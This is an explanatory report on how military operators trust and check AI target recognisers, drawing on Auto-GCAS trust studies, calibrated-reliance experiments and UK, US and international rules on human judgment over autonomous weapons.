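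Several sources can agree and still be wrong if they share the same mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. No AI was involved. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting machines make the decision. An additional source is most useful when it can contradict the others, as a radio beacon showing the position of friendly troops could.

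Time to think is necessary, but there is only weak evidence that it helps by itself. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked once the image returned, but this did not help them because there was nothing more to see. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the AI's advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced excessive trust, but it was about planning healthy meals. Their own participants had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and still changed most of those answers when it disagreed. Recording a first answer would have made the planning trial that Rieks described more informative, but it may do little to reduce the machine's influence.

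The case for limiting the number of nominations each person reviews rests mainly on arithmetic. None of these experiments compared people reviewing ten nominations with people reviewing a hundred, so they don't show how quickly detection falls as the workload grows. The operational evidence is also poor, because the Gaza reports are contested and Minab had been on the list for years. An armed force could measure the effect fairly cheaply by giving trained reviewers the same mistakes at several speeds.

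Few studies have examined the authority to refuse advice. Every participant in these experiments was free to reject it, with no superior who might object, and many still followed it. Formal permission is therefore not enough to ensure independent judgment. It may still be necessary, since Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who obeyed such a procedure would approve mistakes even if unbiased. The researchers propose testing this with whole teams in a laboratory.

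The best-known refusal came from Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computer reported an American missile launch. He judged the warning false and did not pass it on to his superiors, a decision Keating describes as risky. Petrov was right, but he is famous partly because what he did was unusual. To learn how often ordinary officers would refuse, researchers would have to run experiments that include a commander who wants the officer to say yes.

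## What makes operators trust software, and when are they right to?

Petrov was right to doubt his computer, but an officer who doubted every warning would be useless. The operators in the FCAS minutes wanted to trust that their software works and is certified. Trusting it would improve their decisions only if they trusted it less when it was likely to be wrong.

Hobbs and Li point out that psychologists have extensively studied trust in the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the US Air Force cleared for release in 2017 and ASASI, a society of air-safety investigators, later published.

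### How Auto-GCAS takes over

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost their sense of direction or focused on something else. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, about a system the company co-developed, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Engineers first tried to prevent them with warnings. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain why this did not work well enough. The warnings often came when pilots didn't need them, so pilots turned them off, and an unconscious pilot could not respond anyway. Auto-GCAS therefore flies the recovery itself:

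1. It locates the aircraft over a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a crash is imminent, it performs the recovery at the last second and then returns control to the pilot.

To define "the last second", test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers found that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground. They called this margin the "nuisance budget", and any inaccuracy in the map, the sensors or the predicted manoeuvre had to fit within it.

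The 1.5-second limit also determined whether the pilot or the machine should act. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond reliably to a warning, so a useful warning would have to come earlier than the limit, when pilots would consider it a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a nuisance-free warning and that the recovery had to be automatic.

The designers ranked their aims in an unusual order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid a collision. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. If it kept interrupting their missions, they would do so, and it would prevent no crashes.

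### What pilots thought of it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, before the system entered service. Its ability to avoid false alarms contributed most to their trust. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and a recovery manoeuvre that resembled their own training.

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked the pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability. The 11 who did so had mostly begun with too little trust. With experience, their trust rose to slightly below the level that the system's capability justified, and they attributed the remaining gap to "healthy skepticism". Because the pilots estimated the capability themselves, the graph shows that their trust was consistent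 with their own opinion of the system, but not that it matched a measured failure rate. They had also helped to develop the system, which may have made them view it more favourably.

Some pilots came to rely on Auto-GCAS in ways the designers did not intend. Three of the 15 said that having it would change how they fly, and one had felt more comfortable flying lower. The display may encourage this. Its two arrowheads move towards each other and meet when the automatic recovery begins, which helps pilots anticipate it but also shows them how close to the ground they can go. The pilots disagreed about whether the arrowheads should be on by default.

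The first F-16 the system was credited with saving was flying in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. There had been four saves by 2017, according to ASASI's slides. Lockheed Martin describes a cockpit video of another save, in which the aircraft rolls upright as a student pilot who had passed out regains consciousness.

Such stories matter because few pilots see the system work. In one survey of 142 operational pilots, about 12 percent had experienced an activation. The others relied on tests and colleagues' accounts, and those accounts can be wrong. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system had failed in a crash, although the aircraft did not have it installed. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore asked F-16 pilots about the system's reputation, among other things, in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS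 Acceptance and Trust*. Trust may also be easy to lose. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who expected pilots to switch the system off if it made a single mistake.

### Why a target recogniser is a harder case

Auto-GCAS was an easy case in several ways. Software can use physics and a map to calculate whether an aircraft will hit a hill. The system rarely acts, everyone wants the outcome it produces, and the pilot knows within seconds whether it worked. An unnecessary recovery usually interrupts a mission for a few moments.

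An unnecessary attack can kill someone, and the truth about a target may never come out. The US military and a survivor still disagree about who was in the van at Barisha. Operators also get one-sided feedback, because they may learn what they hit, but a vehicle they wrongly rejected drives away. If 5 percent of a recogniser's labels are wrong and the operator learns the truth about one label in ten, the operator would hear of one mistake in every 200 labels on average, perhaps weeks after it happened.

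False alarms are also harder to avoid. Suppose five of 2,000 vehicles are SA-22s, and a recogniser finds all five but mislabels 1 percent of the others as SA-22s. It classifies about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, but about 20 of its 25 markers are false. Operators would have good reason to learn to dismiss the markers, but they would then miss real air-defence vehicles. Engineers could borrow the idea of a nuisance budget by measuring how many false markers operators tolerate before they stop looking carefully.

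### How to measure calibrated trust

According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), researchers have tried to match people's trust to a machine's ability since at least 1987, when Muir proposed a model for decision aids. Many studies ask people how much they trust a system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that such a rating cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because that depends on how the trust compares with what the system can do.

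People's stated trust in software may also not match how they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators perform several simulated flight tasks at once with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. The aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation, but they were more likely to accept its prompts when their workload was high. A sample this small could have missed a modest link between trust and use, but a trust questionnaire alone would be a poor basis for approving a weapon system.

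A better measure uses two rates: how often people follow the system when it is right, and how often they correct it when it is wrong. Someone who always agrees scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PADTHAI-MM, report both rates in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Their participants solved visual puzzles or verbal logic questions with an AI that was right six times out of ten. Each row of the table covers 20 people.

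| Task and what people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual: answer and AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal: answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
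| Verbal: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

If the AI is right with probability *p*, people follow it when it is right at rate *a*, and they correct it when it is wrong at rate *r*, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

People improve on the AI only if they correct more answers than they spoil, which means that (1 − p) × r must be greater than p × (1 − a). Rearranging gives

p < r / (1 − a + r)

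For the best group in the table, the limit is 0.475 / 0.583, or about 81 percent. If the same people reviewed an AI that was right 98 percent of the time and kept the same habits, their accuracy would be about 88 percent. In practice they would probably agree more often with a better AI, and the calculation counts a wrong strike and a missed vehicle as equal errors, which they are not. Still, it shows why human review that improves results with a mediocre recogniser may worsen them with a very good one.

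### What helps people tell right from wrong

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the answer and did not change significantly after the explanation, when it was 48.8 percent. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. The heatmaps came from hiding parts of the image, much as LIME does in the Ethical AI Demonstrator.

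The AI's explanations worked much better for the verbal questions, where the group that saw them was the only one to beat the AI alone. This is probably because readers could check each step of the argument against the question. An operator shown a blurry vehicle with part of it highlighted has much less to check. *AI, Take the Wheel?* (2026) supports this interpretation. In a question-answering task, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12 percent.

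Even a clear explanation can mainly persuade people to agree with the software. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Accuracy still improved because the AI was usually right.

Some participants also saw two separate conclusions from the AI, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the AI more, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. When the two conflicted, people's decisions did not change. A camera and a radar that both identify an SA-22 may provide much better evidence, provided they do not share a weakness. But operators might also overlook a conflict between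 them. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

People's experience with AI matters too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7 percent of cases when it was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Those with experience switched in 51.1 percent of cases when the AI was right and 36.9 percent when it was wrong. They were better at telling good advice from bad, but they also rejected more of the correct answers.

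The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show people how confident an AI is. Stated confidence significantly improved people's reliance on the AI in *Engaging with AI* (2025), while text explanations did not. In *AI, Take the Wheel?*, confidence weakly predicted whether people changed their answers. Cohen and colleagues found that people were most accurate on visual puzzles when the display showed probabilities, but the difference was not significant, and probabilities did not help with verbal questions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which showing confidence made people's trust better calibrated but was not enough to improve their joint decisions with the AI.

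Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 percent if a computer had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the next, and otherwise used the person's answer. A similar rule might spare operators many routine checks, but in a weapon it would take the final decision away from them whenever the software had a clear top choice.

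More information can also increase the workload that operators want to reduce. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on simulated flight tasks with automation that could take over when their workload rose. A display that showed the automation's state and reasons increased their workload and did not significantly increase their trust. Letting aviators choose whether to hand over a task calibrated their reliance better than showing them the reasons. The researchers recommend simple displays by default, with further detail on demand. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly found that explanations helped when people's trust was low, but showing them every time reduced accuracy in a diagnosis task.

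Seeing software's track record should help operators decide how far to trust it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with a combat identification aid, in which people who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not. Operators also need to judge whether one machine's failures are a reason to distrust others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports a simulator study in which an unreliable drone did not lower fighter pilots' trust in the other drones. Continuing to trust the others is sensible if the unreliable drone has a broken camera, but not if all the drones use the same recogniser and it has just mistaken a crane truck for an SA-22.

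The evidence for training operators on failures is less direct. *AI, Take the Wheel?* cites research in which explanations of where and why an AI might fail improved people's reliance more than generic explanations did. The test pilots considered their trained scepticism essential to calibrating their trust, but the interviews had no comparison group without that training. An armed force could test this by showing half its operators a recogniser's known mistakes during training, then comparing both groups on new mistakes.

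### What a certificate might add

A certificate could convey a track record that no single operator has time to build. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser they believed had been extensively tested, and the Auto-GCAS test pilots said their good opinion of the developers had increased their trust before they flew with the system. But the cadets' adviser was right or wrong at random, so believing it had been tested could not help them decide which advice to follow.

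Neither result isolates the effect of a certificate. To do that, researchers could give two groups of operators the same recogniser, tell only one group that an authority had certified it, and measure how often each group followed its correct labels and corrected its wrong ones. A third group could see a certificate that also stated the conditions it covered, such as clear weather. If a plain certificate made operators follow right and wrong labels equally often, it would increase their trust without calibrating it. Stating the conditions would be useful if it made operators more careful in fog.

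### Must the operator understand the system?

A pilot can understand a last-second pull-up, but nobody can fully trace how a large neural network labels a truck. One response is to demand explainable AI. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) cites Lindelauf and Meerveld, two of the researchers who called refusing AI irresponsible, among those who promote explainable AI for military use. A commander who does not know what causes a recogniser to fail cannot set limits that avoid the failure, and may be negligent in using it at all.

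Wood and Rebera think practised judgement can make up for much of what users cannot see. They argue that:

1. Experienced people recognise what matters in a situation without applying a rule, and nobody can write all of this ability into software.
2. They can apply the same ability to a machine and learn the signs that it is reaching its limits, as an animal handler does with an animal.
3. A person with good judgement, good character and a minimal understanding of an opaque system can therefore use it responsibly.

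By default, they would not deploy an opaque system. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and stress, and would have commanders turn to such a system only when their own judgement would otherwise run out. Even then, commanders should first look for a predictable system or a subordinate who can do the job. No one should use an opaque system without knowing what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be.

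The second step is the most doubtful for target recognition. Handlers learn to read an animal because they soon see what it does next, but an operator who rarely learns whether a label was right may gain confidence without gaining skill. Wood and Rebera give the example of an operator who sees on video that a person flagged as a threat is unarmed, and corrects the software. That operator could check the label by eye, but in the FCAS demonstration an unaided person could not recognise the target at all.

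Their rule also conflicts with the operators' wish for as much relief as possible. It uses an imaginary "judgment meter" that runs from 100 to 0. Under the rule, someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day close to 0, because a higher reading means they delegated too much. This is meant to keep people from losing their skills, but a commander at 0 has no judgment left for an unexpected attack at midnight. A safer rule would let people delegate early enough to keep a reserve.

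Explanations often fail to help people find mistakes, so they do not settle the dispute in favour of the other side. Auto-GCAS suggests a standard between the two. Pilots did not have to understand its calculations, but they knew when it would act and what it would do. Operators of a recogniser would need to know which vehicles it confuses and in what conditions. Trainers could test this by showing operators new scenes and asking them to predict the recogniser's mistakes before seeing its answers. This would give operators the quick, reliable feedback that combat seldom provides. They would have to repeat the exercise whenever an update changed the recogniser's mistakes.

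## What official rules require of a project

Armed forces could choose to adopt the tests described so far, but few rules require them to. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European programme such as FCAS is governed mainly by national rules and international law.

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out detailed national rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The nearest American counterpart is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) only offers advice, as does *Responsible by Design* (September 2025), published by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence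 in the Military Domain, an expert body launched by the Netherlands.

| Text | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence staff, and suppliers through their contracts | Mostly the ministry itself |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Senior Pentagon officials, who report to Congress |
| Article 36 | States that joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, Germany and Spain but not the United States | Each state reviews its own weapons |
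| European Defence Agency white paper | Nobody | Nobody |
| *Responsible by Design* | Nobody | Nobody |

### What a British project must show

JSP 936 covers software like the SA-22 recogniser. Its examples include object recognition in surveillance and tools that support decisions, according to the archived copy in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024). "Must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A cover note softens the requirements by calling the document an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

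The first principle, human centricity, differs from the FCAS group's anthropocentrism, despite the similar name. The team must identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of an attack, and assess whether the benefits justify the harm. AI Knowledge Tree's *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development*, a training tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, describes this as balancing the effects on everyone, "not just the operator". The assessment would include the family in the farmhouse, whom a design centred on the operator might overlook. But a team could complete this assessment and still build a weapon that attacks without human approval.

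The second principle, responsibility, comes closer to the promise of a human decision-maker. The project must state where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable in every context where forces will use the system. JSP 936 adds that the operator is not solely responsible for how the system behaves; someone must also answer for the training data, for instance.

Other requirements give engineers more to work with. The last column applies a selection to the recogniser.

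| What JSP 936 asks for | Status | What it could mean for the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| An analysis of which functions people and AI perform, leaving no gap in accountability | Must | The team records who decides on an attack and who answers for the labels |
| Human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria | Must | "Operators shall reject 90 percent of planted false targets" would qualify |
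| Tests across the operating conditions, including their limits and realistic rare cases | Must | Testers include fog, netting and crane trucks |
| Tests of old and new behaviour after an update | Must | A retrained model repeats the earlier tests |
| A statement on any product that AI helped to make | Must | An intelligence report discloses that software identified the vehicle |
| Alternative sources of information when AI advises an operator | Should | The team identifies a radar reading that the operator can consult |
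| An expert check when AI supports risky decisions | Should | An analyst examines the image before the attack |

JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, giving people information from a source other than the machine, which is the best-supported way to help them catch the machine's mistakes. The rule on disclosing the use of AI is compulsory, and that kind of disclosure might have helped with the Chinese ship.

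JSP 936 contains no performance figures. Developers must set targets and show that the system meets them, with greater confidence where failure would be more dangerous. If AI replaces a human decision, they may be able to argue that it is no riskier than the person was, whereas Cummings would require it to be better. Developers may also use a model whose individual outputs nobody can explain, provided tests establish its overall performance and risk.

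#### Who approves the risk

Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating. Projects with the lowest ratings can get approval within their own organisation, while those with the highest go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating used to decide who approves a project should reflect the risk that remains when every safeguard works as intended.

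That assumption is generous when the safeguard is a person. Suppose 2 in 100 of the recogniser's labels are wrong, and the project counts on operators to reject 90 percent of the mistakes. This leaves 0.2 mistakes per 100 labels. If tired operators reject only half, one mistake per 100 remains, five times as many. By then, the project may have obtained approval based on the lower figure. To avoid this, it could measure the share of mistakes operators catch before it calculates the rating.

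The ministry does most of the checking itself. Each of its main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. All have now named an officer, and an ethics panel of outside experts has met ten times, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). JSP 936 recommends but does not require an independent ethics check for large or ethically risky projects.

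Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. In June 2026, Cockburn and Farrow published a review of the practical difficulties of applying the directive. According to a summary on the site Pulse Augur, assurance methods need further development. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has issued a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important guide to the evidence the ministry expects.

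Suppliers must meet the same standards as the ministry's own developers, as the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). But these standards bind a company through its contract. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor a model's performance "at an appropriate rate", and *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that this requirement does not yet translate into concrete contract terms. A supplier could therefore deliver a recogniser that passes its first tests without having agreed to measure its performance six months later.

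### Judgment without a human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, explains that the phrase requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). For example, a person might assess the area and decide to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously.

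The one-hour search for an SA-22 could therefore comply with the directive even if nobody confirmed the vehicle. The directive has firmer requirements, such as the rule Deveraux describes for a weapon that cannot finish its mission within its limits. But a designer cannot tell from the word "appropriate" how many seconds the operator needs or what the screen must show.

The approval process may affect a design more than this phrase does. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. They can ask for test results and refuse permission. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the process if there is an urgent military need. Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, identify the weapon, and give the reasons and expected duration. Until the end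 of 2029, Congress also receives yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

These reviews apply to autonomous weapons, so a recogniser that only advises an operator may not need them. The 2026 act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, covering ethical principles as well as performance. It is due in June 2027. But the act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most consequential systems may have fewer. A specialised targeting tool could easily be one of them.

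### The legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. Each state organises its own reviews, no international body checks them, and governments seldom publish the results.

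The reviewers consider the weapon as forces expect to use it, which allows them to ask about the operator. For the drone by the wood, they might ask:

- Can a trained operator tell an SA-22 from a crane truck with the images and time available?
- How often did operators in trials reject a wrong label?
- Can the operator stop an attack if someone walks out of the farmhouse?
- What does the drone do if it loses contact?

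If the weapon is accurate enough to be lawful only because operators catch its mistakes, the reviewers need evidence that operators do catch them. JSP 936 requires the analysis of human and machine functions to also supply evidence for legal reviews. Operators' responses to the planted false targets would be useful evidence too.

The review still cannot guarantee that a human makes the final decision. Its purpose is to determine whether the law forbids the weapon, and a weapon that reliably distinguished military targets in an empty desert might pass without an operator. It is also debatable whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. If a state decides that it does not, lawyers may review the missile but not the software that recommended its target. As with certification, frequent updates can also make a finding out of date.

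### Advice for European projects

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU states develop military capabilities together, describes its white paper as "food for thought". Defence ministries approved the text before publication and "may use it as a reference point", but no project has to follow it. Staff of the Italian and Romanian ministries and of Airbus, Thales, Indra and the missile maker MBDA helped write it. The companies understand the engineering, but would also have to meet any obligations that resulted from the paper.

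The document could be more useful to an engineer than its non-binding status suggests. It has a chapter on human factors with a table of requirements, proposes a process for buying AI, and explains value-based engineering, the method behind IEEE 7000. It also recommends relying more on run-time assurance. It compares civilian and military operating conditions, which matters for target recognition because military targets hide on purpose. A ministry could make any of this binding by copying it into a contract.

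The Global Commission's report depends on governments in the same way. Its title expresses much the same aim as the FCAS group's "ethics by design", but a company can ignore its advice unless a state or buyer adopts it.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The US government spent much of 2026 trying to adopt AI faster. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. His strategy memo stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.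 The Pentagon thus objected to a supplier's attempt to impose a stricter limit than the directive does.

On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures to adopt the most advanced models quickly, and ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write rules on autonomous weapons into law. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of such weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it also specified what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would require of a design. As Liang summarises them, the rules would require systems that:

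- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end the operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

Engineers could test most of these requirements directly, for instance by ordering a weapon to stop and timing its response. The last requirement would be harder to test for a learned recogniser, which has no readable logic to record. A project might have to store the image, the recogniser's score and the software version instead.

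Under the bill, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check whether systems worked in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The same year's budget request, however, proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could reveal a fault that several units had each seen only once. Finally, the bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

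Even these rules would not require a person to confirm each target, since an operator on the loop would satisfy them. They include much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe as aiming to keep human authority over lethal force. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps in civilian protection remained.

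The House version, passed on 22 July, required the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left more of the details to the department. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed. The announcement does not mention the autonomy rules, so it does not show that they survived.

#### What counts as an autonomous weapon

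Both the directive and any law that replaces it depend on a definition of "autonomous weapons". Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means, and argues for updating the existing definitions.

One bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do after someone switches it on, which is to choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A drone that always waits for confirmation would fall outside this definition. But if a commander can switch confirmation off, the definition arguably covers the drone even while confirmation is on, because the drone is capable of attacking by itself. A narrower definition, based on how forces normally use the drone, would exempt it until somebody changed the setting, so reviewers would have no chance to examine the autonomous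 mode before it was installed.

#### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. JSP 936 would not rule out autonomous targeting within such a network. It doesn't list permitted or forbidden systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system performs a task rather than on the task itself. The ministry accepts that some concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that developers could modify a system to give people meaningful control. British designers of an autonomous weapon would therefore have to explain how people control it.

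On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding. Engineers cannot yet derive a requirement from this decision. But a combat network may remain in service for decades, so its designers have a reason to make a human confirmation step easy to add later.

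### Room to adapt or room to evade

Flexible wording makes practical sense because some operators have much less time to decide than others. A law that gave every operator 30 seconds to confirm a target would prevent a frigate from defending itself against a missile that arrives sooner. Lowering the minimum to three seconds would suit the frigate, but it would also let the builder of a surveillance drone give its operator only three seconds when ten minutes might be available. The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" allows a higher standard for the drone than for the frigate, and JSP 936 requires each project to explain its choice.

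But the same wording can let a weak design pass. Suppose two companies offer a drone for the one-hour search. Alder's drone gives the operator a radar reading and 30 seconds to decide, and in trials its operators rejected 90 percent of planted false targets. Birch's gives the operator a label and three seconds, and the company tested only whether the confirm button works.

Both companies could claim "appropriate levels of human judgment" under Directive 3000.09. Birch could meet the Senate committee's requirements for supervision and intervention by adding a monitoring screen, a stop button, manual control and a log. Under JSP 936, Birch would also need acceptance criteria for its human-factors requirements. It might propose "Operators shall respond within three seconds", which tests speed rather than judgement. Birch's drone would fail only if an official or a legal reviewer asked what an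 operator can work out in three seconds and insisted on evidence.

Whether flexible wording is defensible therefore depends on who sets the criteria and who can refuse approval. Both are usually part of the organisation that wants the weapon. Lawmakers could keep the flexibility to have different figures for the frigate and the drone, but make evasion harder by requiring buyers to set those figures before they see any product and by having an independent office measure the results.

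If a project had to give operators more time or better information to win approval, that would be good evidence that the existing rules change designs. Outsiders are unlikely to find such a project while the British toolkit is closed to them and American officials conduct their reviews internally. Publishing the yearly British assurance statements, with secret details removed, would be an easy first step.
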